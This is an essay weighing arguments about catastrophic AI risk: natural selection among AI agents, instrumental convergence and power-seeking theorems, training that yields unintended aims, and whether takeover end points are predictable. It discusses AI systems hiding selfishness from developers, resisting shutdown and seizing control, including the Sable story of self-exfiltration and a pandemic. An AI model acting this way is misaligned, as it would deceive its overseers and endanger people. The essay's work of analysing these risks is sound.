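Here z is a trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and Cov(w, z), their covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of the AI agents in use obey the law strictly and half bend it. If firms copy the lax agents 10 per cent more often than the strict ones in each round, the lax agents' share rises to 52.4 per cent after one round and 72 per cent after ten. If lawsuits and angry customers lead firms to copy the lax agents 10 per cent less often, their share falls to 26 per cent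 after ten rounds. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases and imply that some traits will spread, but to learn which ones, we need to know what makes firms copy an agent.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this gap. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody is choosing which variants spread, but people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and will try to get rid of those that seem deceitful or hungry for power. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and a narrower one, blind selection, to show that it produces selfishness.

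They point out that AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution in other respects. Developers borrow ideas from competitors' systems, so lines of descent become tangled, and they sometimes replace a design instead of changing it gradually. The further a process departs from gradual change along separate lines of descent, the less we can infer about it from evolution in the wild.

This comparison with domestic animals does not show that AI will be safe. Some breeders want fierce dogs, and an army may want lethal machines. More seriously, people can only select for what they notice. Breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers who reward a system for seeming honest may similarly get one that only seems honest. Boudry and Friederich discuss a system that hides its selfishness because it understands what its developers are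 looking for. They answer that this example assumes the system is already selfish, and that selection would explain its selfishness only if the trait had built up over many generations without the developers noticing and acting against it. That answer defends their claim about natural selection, but does little to address deception from other causes.

Both sides agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, they would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and selection could then favour the traits that Hendrycks fears. Hendrycks accepts that his argument depends on competition, and that worldwide coordination might suspend that competition.

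If Hendrycks is right, developers in a competitive market can't keep restrictions that drive customers away, generation after generation, and still gain ground on less careful competitors. Careful systems could still become more common if care attracted customers, so we would need to measure how the restrictions affect the number of customers. If Boudry and Friederich are right, a trait won't spread when developers and buyers can see it, dislike it and easily avoid it. Lewontin's conditions alone would allow both the success of those careful developers and the spread of the disliked trait.

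### Means that suit almost any goal

A machine might also seek power because power would help it achieve its goal, even if nobody had selected it to seek power. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently advanced system will try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from being altered. Omohundro calls these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea the *instrumental convergence* thesis. He argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical theorem.

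Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's surroundings as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway. It can switch itself off for good, or enter one of three rooms and stay there. It cares only about where it ends up, and the four end states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to it in some order. In six of the 24 possible orders, being off is worth the most, so the robot switches itself off. In the other 18, it does better by staying on. The robot need not value being on for its own sake, because staying on lets it choose among three end states, while switching off leads to only one. With 99 rooms, switching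 off would be the best choice in only one order in 100.

Turner and colleagues prove a general result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. For any reward function, under at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states, the agent can do as well as possible without ending up in the "off" state. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore make it best to stay alive, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

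"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best reward the agent could obtain from there. If each end state is worth a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, a state from which the agent can choose between two end states has 2/3, and one with three to choose from has 3/4. Optimal policies do not always seek power. In one example, a slower path gives access to three end states and a more direct path to only two of them. The slower path offers more power, but the direct path is best whenever the agent prefers one of the two end states it leads to, which happens two-thirds of the time.

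The proof covers agents that behave optimally in a finite world. Turner and colleagues note that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result to many agents that do not behave optimally. But both papers compare the number of goals that favour each option, and critics doubt that such a count can be used to predict how a trained system will behave.

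Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows what can go wrong with an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose an engineer replaces the "off" switch in our hallway with a door to a hundred linked rooms, where the robot can only count sheep and from which it can never return. Counting sheep is now the best choice under most reward functions, so by the same reasoning we could make almost any dangerous AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If we object that a sensible robot would see no difference between one sheep room and another, we are assuming that it values similar states similarly. But then we can no longer predict its choice by counting states. The theorem is still true, but to apply it we have to decide what counts as a separate state, and that depends on what the agent cares about.

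In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to a creationist argument. Some creationists argue that evolution could never have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible proteins work, but evolution builds on what already works instead of drawing proteins at random. Developers similarly start from human data and existing models. A theorist can reply that random goals only represent our ignorance. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for instance, Christian Tarsney defines a convergent instrumental goal by what an agent with randomly generated preferences would probably choose. He finds some truth in the claim that agents will pursue power by default, but expects it to have limited predictive value because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants.

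In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gives an imaginary agent random desires, and finds support for only part of Bostrom's list. The agent tends to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to choose options that leave it more choices later, but Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources. His critics object that he compares particular plans, which can miss a first step that most plans share. If 90 of an agent's 100 possible plans begin with getting better tools and its preferences are random, any given plan is as likely as not to beat any other, but there is a 90 per cent chance that its favourite begins with getting better tools. Another objection is that he treats an agent's liking for each outcome as independent of its liking for similar ones. Gallow has answered that he chose the most natural way of spreading probability over desires, and has asked critics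 which distribution they would use instead. He concedes that he does not know which of the tendencies he found would be stronger when they conflict.

Even if power is useful for most goals, an agent may not pursue it. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An agent that does pursue power may want only a little. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors. The prediction that AI will take control from humanity therefore needs a further premise about how strongly the AI will want power and how little it will care about the effects on people.

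*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, questions whether a rational agent must protect its goals. The paper argues that rationality requires us to take the means to our goals, but someone who gives up a goal no longer has it, so she never fails to pursue a goal she holds. Omohundro's supporters can answer that a machine that wants to prove theorems next year can foresee that it will prove fewer if it stops wanting to.

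The claim that power is useful to an agent is, by itself, compatible with any behaviour. Turner and colleagues' theorem is also compatible with any single agent switching itself off, since shutdown is the robot's best choice in six of the 24 orders. If we also assume that developers choose goals without regard to whether those goals favour shutdown, and that training makes agents nearly optimal, we can rule out a large population in which most agents readily let people switch them off. Developers do pay attention to shutdown, however. If their agents accept it, a defender of instrumental convergence can say that training counteracted the tendency, but should then expect agents without that training to resist more often.

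### Training and unintended preferences

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training itself gives models the wrong aims, whatever developers intend. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another companion page to their book, starts with squirrels, which hoard nuts without planning for winter. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts survived more often, and evolution could produce that urge much more easily than a brain that understands seasons. Human tastes developed in a similar way. Our ancestors could not calculate the nutritional value of food, but those who enjoyed sweet things got more calories. Now that we can make food to suit our taste, the foods we like most are often bad for us.

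An observer who knew that evolution had given early humans a taste for sugar, and no concern for nutrition itself, might have predicted that they would one day want sweet things that did them no good, but could not have predicted ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of prediction, which Hayek called a pattern prediction, about AI. They think the exact preferences of a trained model are practically impossible to foresee but will almost certainly differ from the ones its developers intended.

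One proposed mechanism is that gradient descent strengthens whatever produces the required behaviour, and more than one aim may produce it. If people reward a model for helpful answers, "help the user" and "get the user to say you were helpful" may earn the same reward throughout training. The two aims lead to different behaviour only later, for example when a user wants praise for a foolish plan. Developers cannot fix this by rewarding the model more, because both aims would earn the extra reward.

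Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare evolution to training a program that in turn trains a network, which makes the result hard to predict. They argue that gradient descent is closer to the way a brain learns. If children grow up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can safely predict that they will think so too. By this comparison, people who train an AI get what they train for.

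Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up roughly a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. Evolution had to build brains from few instructions, so it favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from seeming to be good friends, and the simplest way to seem like a good friend was to be one. A network with billions of parameters has room for many separate rules about what to say and when, so it can learn to sound friendly without becoming friendly.

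So the fact that gradient descent adjusts every parameter doesn't settle the dispute, which is about what a trained model will do in situations unlike its training data. That fact explains only why the model fits those data closely. The lending example is also less helpful than it looks, because evolution prepared children's brains to learn the customs of the people around them. On the other hand, none of our ancestors had the concept of a gene, so evolution could not have made anyone care about spreading genes. But language models learn a great deal about what their developers want, because people have written so much about human wishes.

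Thorstad gives an example of such understanding. He asked GPT-4o, by then an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad contrasts this with an agent that researchers trained in 2022 to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model can understand a value without having it, just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk. So GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew what people would want, but is weaker evidence of what it would do with real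 power.

Predicting a mismatch is also easy if any mismatch counts. Thorstad points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, meaning its aims would differ from those its developers intended. We should expect at least that much error, but an error that small would hardly matter. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human beings, or cares about something else so much that it outweighs them. The comparison with evolution doesn't show how large the mismatch will be. People use contraception, which defeats what evolution selected for, but most parents still love their children.

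If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no powerful AI built by present methods will have aims that match its developers' intentions in situations far from its training. Nobody can check this directly until such an AI exists. If their claim also applies to weaker models, no training could remove every mismatch in those models, including mismatches in new situations. Barnett and colleagues' view rules out a model that consistently pursues an aim unrelated to its data and its training objective, which is easier to look for. A model's desire for self-preservation might not contradict their view, because human writing is full of that desire.

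### Inventions in a fixed order

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for making untestable claims, but they also defend a sweeping theory. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), an essay published by Mechanize, they argue that people discover technologies in an order largely set by physical constraints and economic incentives. They say each invention needs earlier ones, and once it is possible and profitable, somebody will make it. They conclude that AI will eventually automate the whole economy whether or not any particular company helps. Mechanize sells simulated work tasks that developers use to train AI, and it aims to automate all labour. The theory suits the firm, because if automation is inevitable, nobody can blame Mechanize for causing it. This doesn't make the theory false, but it is a reason to check the evidence carefully.

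Historians call the strong form of this view *technological determinism*. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version in his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* He noted that people often make the same invention independently at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps far ahead of what came before. Nobody could have built a nuclear power station in 1700, because that requires steel, electricity and atomic physics. Heilbroner thought technology strongly shaped society only in certain periods, especially under capitalism, where competition rewards new machines.

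Many inventions occurred to more than one person at about the same time. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same cheap method of making aluminium. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. Whole societies have converged too. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found cities, markets, taxes, calendars and writing, although the two populations had been separate for more than 10,000 years.

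Lists of duplicate inventions have the same weakness as lists of convergent species, because they leave out the inventions that nobody made. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated how duplicates can arise by chance. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random, two or more people will reach for the same apple in about 264 cases, but nobody will reach for 368 of the apples. Inventions can therefore be duplicated often while many others are missed. Even if someone picks the remaining apples later, as a determinist may reply, the order in which people pick them depends partly on luck.

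Some inventions came very late. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as we know, never built carts. Determinists can explain this case, because there were no large animals to pull carts. The wheeled suitcase is harder to explain, since Bernard Sadow patented his only in 1972, three years after people had walked on the Moon. People abandoned other technologies or did not take them further. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 and then stopped. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. Determinists can say that supersonic flight was too expensive and that human cloning promised little profit, and they may well be right. But if they infer low profits from the fact that people did not use a technology, their theory can explain any outcome.

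A broad line of development may also leave important details open. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that most nuclear power stations use ordinary water to cool the reactor partly because the American navy had chosen that design for submarines. Manufacturers gained experience with it, and other designs, some of them perhaps better, never caught up. On this account, even if people were bound to develop nuclear power, they could have settled on a different kind of reactor. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) makes a similar argument about AI. Researchers knew the main ideas behind neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks became practical on a large scale only when people ran them on graphics chips, which companies had developed largely for video games. Determinists can point out that neural networks became practical once suitable hardware existed, as their theory suggests. Hooker can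 answer that the hardware favoured one approach to AI over others for reasons that had little to do with AI.

The theory of fixed order rules out an invention appearing before the things it needs. It would also be hard to reconcile with an invention that was possible, cheap and clearly profitable but that every competing firm and country left unused for decades. Applying this test requires estimating the profit before seeing whether anyone makes the invention. Wheeled suitcases already count somewhat against the theory, though they were worth far less than the automation of all work would be. For AI, the theory rules out a lasting agreement among rich countries to forgo highly profitable automation, but it allows them to delay it by some years, or to choose which kind of AI does the work and how much control people keep over it.

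## Can the end be predicted when the steps cannot?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu predict that AI will eventually automate the whole economy, but not which companies will do it or in what year. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but not how. Both groups forecast an *end point*, the state a process finally reaches, but not the steps that lead there. Barnett evidently thinks some end points are predictable, yet in 2024 he rejected Yudkowsky's claim to have found one. To judge between them, we need to know what makes the end of a process easier to predict than its middle.

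### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide questions about the future into "hard calls" and "easy calls" in the introduction to their book. Quirk quotes their two main examples in a review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly not win. If you drop an ice cube into a glass of hot water, nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that in such cases "we know where almost all paths lead."

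The lottery forecast is easy because we know how the draw works. If players choose six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible combinations, and the machine makes each of them equally likely. Not knowing which numbers will come up would not be enough to justify the forecast. Suppose there were a 30 per cent chance that a friend had rigged the draw in your favour. You would still not know which balls were coming, but you could no longer be almost certain of losing.

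The ice forecast also relies on knowing how much heat is available. Melting 20 grams of ice at 0°C takes about 6,700 joules, and 200 grams of water give up about 840 joules for each degree they cool. Water at 80°C can therefore melt the cube by cooling about eight degrees. In an insulated glass of water at 5°C, the water would reach 0°C after melting only 12 or 13 grams, and the rest of the cube would stay frozen. The molecules move unpredictably in both glasses, so we could not tell the two outcomes apart without knowing the available heat.

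Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even an easy call can fail. Their example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived in 1972 when her plane broke up about ten kilometres above the ground. But Quirk objects that their comparison with physics implies the certainty of a natural law, and guesses that they are not quite that sure.

### Winning by moves that nobody foresees

Yudkowsky had already used chess to make a similar point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), which imagines a game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell them apart by their moves, since he would guess the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is still testable, because it makes final positions in which Kasparov has won more likely, and a great many others would count against it. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict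 the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, he and Soares use the chess program Stockfish 17 instead. They could not predict its moves without playing as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it would beat them.

*Vingean uncertainty* explains how you can predict the end without predicting the steps. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, and before each of its moves you estimate the probability of every legal move. An imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using exactly your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you probably missed something. You can predict the result better than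 your move forecasts alone would allow, because you also know that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

The chess example depends on knowing the player's aim, as Yudkowsky says. He also gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict the arrival, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. One commenter on the essay compares this to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. The commenter adds that we can trust such a forecast without understanding the mechanism if we have seen the result stay the same while the actions varied. We have such a record for Kasparov but not for a superintelligence, since none exists yet.

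Barnett has raised several other doubts about the chess example. He asks why a superhuman AI and humanity would be playing a game that only one can win, why all the humans should count as one player and all the AIs as the other, and whether the AI would be trying to win at all. He also asks what winning means, since an AI could end up with more resources than we have without killing anyone. The rules of chess settle these questions, but a forecaster has to answer them separately for AI, and Barnett thinks the argument looks much weaker once someone does.

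### What an end point implies about the middle

Barnett made these criticisms in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In May 2024 MIRI announced that it would try to persuade the major powers to shut down the most advanced AI development, because it believed nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Barnett called the claim that end points are easier to predict than the steps a "cop-out," because it seemed to reverse the usual pattern in forecasting without a good reason.

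One commenter replied that the claim was ordinary, since we can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Barnett answered that this example compares an average with a single event, and that the climate of 2040 is no harder to predict than the climate of 2100. The commenter then offered a case where the later date is easier to predict. One estimate has the Gulf Stream collapsing before 2095, with 2050 as the middle date. If that is right, we can be more than 95 per cent sure that it will have collapsed by 2100, but only about 60 per cent sure that it will still be flowing in 2040. Climate scientists dispute the estimate, but the reasoning is valid.

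The same commenter gave two more examples. An unstable atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but after an hour, or 60 half-lives, the chance that it has not decayed is about one in a billion billion. In chemistry, the substances that form briefly during a reaction can be very hard even to observe, while the stable mixture at the end is easy to predict.

Barnett accepted the chemical example, because both theory and experiment show that reactions settle into an equilibrium. He asked why AI should have one, and why it should depend so little on how people develop the technology. He added that even if there is an equilibrium, it takes more evidence to show that all humans are dead in it. The example of diamond supports his point. At ordinary pressure, graphite is the more stable form of carbon, so a chemist can correctly name graphite as the end point for the diamond in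 a ring, but at room temperature the change is too slow for any owner to see. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast a process approaches its stable state as well as what that state is.

Another commenter took a position between the two sides, arguing that a theory about a later time need not predict everything that happens earlier, but usually makes some predictions of its own about the earlier period. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it next month, though perhaps not what colour it is. A forecast of the climate in 2100 implies something about 2040 and 2070. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had a figure for the second month. The commenter applied the same reasoning to scale, pointing out that anyone who can explain how a nuclear war would kill billions can explain how one bomb would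 kill millions.

Radioactive decay is only an apparent exception. An atom about to decay looks like any other, but physicists know the half-life only because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms. If the half-life is one minute, they can predict that half of a large sample will have decayed after one minute, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three, though they can't predict the middle of any one atom's history. The history of AI resembles a single atom more than a sample, so a theorist who can't predict its middle needs other cases that the same theory covers, as Lenski had with his twelve flasks of bacteria.

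A defender in the thread denied that early predictions are always necessary. Leonardo da Vinci expected people to fly because birds do, and he was right, although his designs were wrong. Human brains likewise show that intelligence is possible, and nothing suggests that ours is the greatest that physics allows. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but denied that anyone can infer from this that a catastrophe is more than 80 per cent likely this century unless the world pauses. Birds showed that flight was possible, but Leonardo could not have learned from them what people would use aeroplanes for.

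### One ending or two

An end point can be easy to predict even when its timing is not. Suppose an irreversible event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each year in which it has not happened yet. The chance that it has not happened after 30 years is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent, so the chance that it has happened is about 96 per cent. The most likely single year is the first, at only 10 per cent, and the chance that the event happens within the first seven years is close to 50 per cent.

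The odds change if a rival event is also irreversible and whichever comes first rules out the other. If each has a 10 per cent chance each year, there is an 80 per cent chance that neither happens in a given year. After 30 years, it is 99.9 per cent certain that one of them has happened, but the chance that it was the original event is about 50 per cent, compared with 96 per cent without the rival.

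| Rival's chance each year | Original event has happened by year 30 | Rival has happened by year 30 | Neither has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 1% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

If the original event has a yearly chance of a and its rival has a yearly chance of b, the original event happens first with probability a / (a + b). Waiting longer makes us surer that one of them has happened, but not surer which one. So a forecaster who knows only that the present situation cannot last has not yet predicted what will replace it.

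The first calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays at 10 per cent. If people instead get better at preventing the event, so that its yearly chance falls by a fifth each year (from 10 per cent to 8, then 6.4, and so on), the chance that it ever happens is only about 40 per cent.

A similar calculation applies to the possible routes to an event. A story with ten likely steps may have only an 11 per cent chance of coming true, but if 20 separate routes each have that chance, at least one succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the outcome can be far more probable than any one story about it. But if all 20 routes also depend on one condition that has only a 30 per cent chance of holding, the total falls to about 27 per cent, and adding more routes that depend on it cannot raise the total above 30 per cent.

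An end point is easy to predict if many paths lead towards it, those paths do not all depend on one doubtful condition, they really lead to the same outcome, no rival outcome would last, and the causes persist for long enough. How specifically the end point is described also matters. Almost any path leads to a world that AI has changed somehow, but such a vague forecast rules out very little.

### Many paths to catastrophe

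Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, runs it unobserved, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. On the book's website, they explain that the story gives alternatives at several points to show that none of them ends well. Quirk warns that readers may reject the argument because one scenario seems implausible, even though only one of many routes has to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology we have not thought of, just as the Spanish brought guns that were new to the people of Mexico.

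*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) draws the opposite lesson from Sable. Each obstacle in the story shows where people could have stopped Sable. Companies could guard their models better, and biological laboratories could improve their security. Cheap language models could read everything a more advanced system writes and look for signs of malice. Such precautions matter because they can block many plans at once. A system that can't copy itself or act unobserved can't carry out any plan that begins that way, whatever the later steps would have been. Kraus also doubts that even a superintelligence could quickly invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories.

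How far we accept the argument from many routes therefore depends partly on how much more capable than us we imagine the system to be. But every route also requires that the system be inclined to take control in the first place. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve its creators. A participant in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* thread understood Soares to believe that his case does not depend on a single chain of premises, but did not know what the alternatives were. Without knowing the alternatives, we can't tell whether they avoid this condition or only add ways an AI could win once it is met.

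### One destination for unknown aims

The easy predictions about Stockfish and the drive to the airport rely on a known aim, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence's aims are practically impossible to foresee. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they explain that minds that are very good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to check them against. Minds that are very good at steering events, however, may steer towards entirely different results, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, then, growing intelligence does not lead AI systems to the same end.

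This invites the objection that a theory cannot treat a system's aims as unknowable and its effects as known. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on AI risk, argue that we can't solve this problem by appealing to what a system wants. If its wants are just a summary of what it does, we must already know what it will do. If it learned them in training, we can't be sure what it learned. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze may have learned only to seek red things. Engineers could avoid the problem by writing the wants in directly, but nobody knows how to do that for systems of this kind. The essay therefore gives no probability of catastrophe, though it presents the argument as a reason to think catastrophe more likely.

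The objection fails as a point of logic. Suppose a new neighbour moves in upstairs, and all you know is that he plays either the drums, the trumpet or the electric guitar. You can predict noise without knowing the instrument. If he might instead be a keen reader, you need to know how likely that is. In general, the probability of catastrophe is a sum over the possible aims:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(aim) × P(catastrophe, given that aim)

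We can predict human extinction without knowing which aim an AI system has if nearly every aim would very probably lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this is the case, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with resources that people need to live. Their forecast is coherent, but it depends on what a machine indifferent to people would do and on how likely we think it is that machines will not be indifferent.

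Invented figures can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a superintelligence that doesn't care about people causes a catastrophe 90 per cent of the time, one that cares about them somewhat does so 20 per cent of the time, and one with the intended aims 2 per cent.

| Doesn't care | Cares somewhat | Has intended aims | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 1% | 86% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
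| 10% | 30% | 60% | 16% |

People who accept the top row and people who accept the bottom row may agree that they can't name the exact aim. They disagree about how training affects a model, which we can study in present systems. Anyone who uses the lottery to justify the top row has to assume that training draws aims more or less at random. But developers are trying to get a particular result, so they are more like the friend who may have rigged the draw.

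*Vingean uncertainty* offers a way to recognise that something has a purpose without knowing what the purpose is. If we found an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could infer that it moves energy efficiently to serve some goal. But the pipes and cables would not show how much energy the aliens wanted or what they did with any animals already living on the site. Similarly, instrumental convergence supports a forecast of a system's means, but not of how far it would go or how little it would care about us.

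Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, more abstractly, that a highly intelligent system is unpredictable. An agent can't know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a simple procedure could tell us for certain whether an intelligent agent would do harm, the agent could run it on itself and learn its decision in advance. They conclude that no such procedure exists. But they concede that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, since a person can be fairly confident, without deliberating, that she won't eat ice cream for dinner. They doubt that anyone has a reliable way to put error margins on such forecasts for AI. That is a good reason to distrust a figure such as the 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI that, according to Kraus, Yudkowsky once gave a journalist, and an equally good reason to distrust a confident forecast of safety.

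### Rival outcomes that could last

One alternative to catastrophe is that nobody builds a superintelligence. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "If," and they want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop dangerous research. They therefore claim to know what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, but not that building one is inevitable. Quirk ends the review with a similar case, the people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within a few decades. They were right about the danger but underestimated our ability to avoid it.

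However, a treaty is a less secure alternative than it looks, because it has to hold every year, and a single failure could be enough to lead to extinction. An agreement with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Supporters of a treaty can answer that its collapse would not mean immediate catastrophe, and that people could use the decades before then to learn how to build AI safely.

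A superintelligence with good aims would be a more lasting alternative to catastrophe. If it came first, it might stop anyone from building a hostile one, and that outcome could be just as irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that this is possible, but they think the chance is tiny with anything like our present knowledge. So the prediction depends on how the two chances compare, like a and b in the formula, and they and their critics disagree about the size of b.

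Kraus suggests a third possibility, in which no single system can take over because billions of people and perhaps billions of capable AI agents stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if we can't control the aims of one system, we can't control the others either, and the AIs might cooperate and leave us out. Kraus answers that the agents' aims might not need to be perfect to prevent such collusion. It is also unclear how long this balance would last. If power kept shifting between the agents, the balance might eventually give way to one of the other outcomes.

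### Causes that persist

Barnett's forecast of automation best meets this condition. People have wanted cheaper work for centuries, and every company that profits from automation has a reason to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect disaster because developers can't reliably give an AI the aims they intend, a failure developers have commercial as well as moral reasons to fix. Their book's central claim covers only AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, so it stops applying if those change enough.

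Kraus gives several reasons why they might change in time. Developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Lost jobs, scams or an attack with a biological weapon could alarm the public and lead governments to regulate. In the story of Sable, by contrast, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus finds it hard to believe that the rest of the world would change so little while AI advanced so far. If he is right, the yearly chance of catastrophe might fall as it did in the calculation above, and waiting longer would not make the end point certain.

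Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this learning would stop working when we needed it. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone, developers can test their methods on it and correct mistakes. Once it is strong enough, the methods have to work the first time. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't test in exactly the conditions it will meet or bring back for repair. They also doubt that AI could do the research for us, because people could not tell which of its proposed solutions were right.

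Kraus replies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect such a sharp divide between systems that are safe to study and systems that are not. He suspects they are thinking of something like the difference between chimpanzees and humans, whose abilities are far greater although their brains are only a few times larger. If abilities grow gradually instead, a method that worked on one generation would probably need only small corrections for the next, and developers would see many lesser failures before a fatal one was possible. The end point Yudkowsky and Soares expect is therefore much easier to predict if progress includes a sudden jump, and whether it does is a question about the path.

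## How can a theory that states only a tendency be tested?

Whether AI will make a sudden jump is hard to settle by argument alone, so it would help if the rival theories made different predictions about something we can observe today. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares have never named such a prediction. They also say that the two did not anticipate language models or predict that systems as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly. When such evidence appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their theory had always been compatible with it.

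Barnett and colleagues think one prediction does follow from the theory and has failed. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and developers keep giving these systems new tools. If training produced alien aims, they argue, we should expect to catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and we rarely if ever do.

In a reply titled *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. denies that this follows. S.K. argues that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that attacked us now would gain nothing. If that is right, both sides should expect present models to behave well. Their good behaviour then isn't evidence for one theory over the other, and we need other evidence to choose between them.

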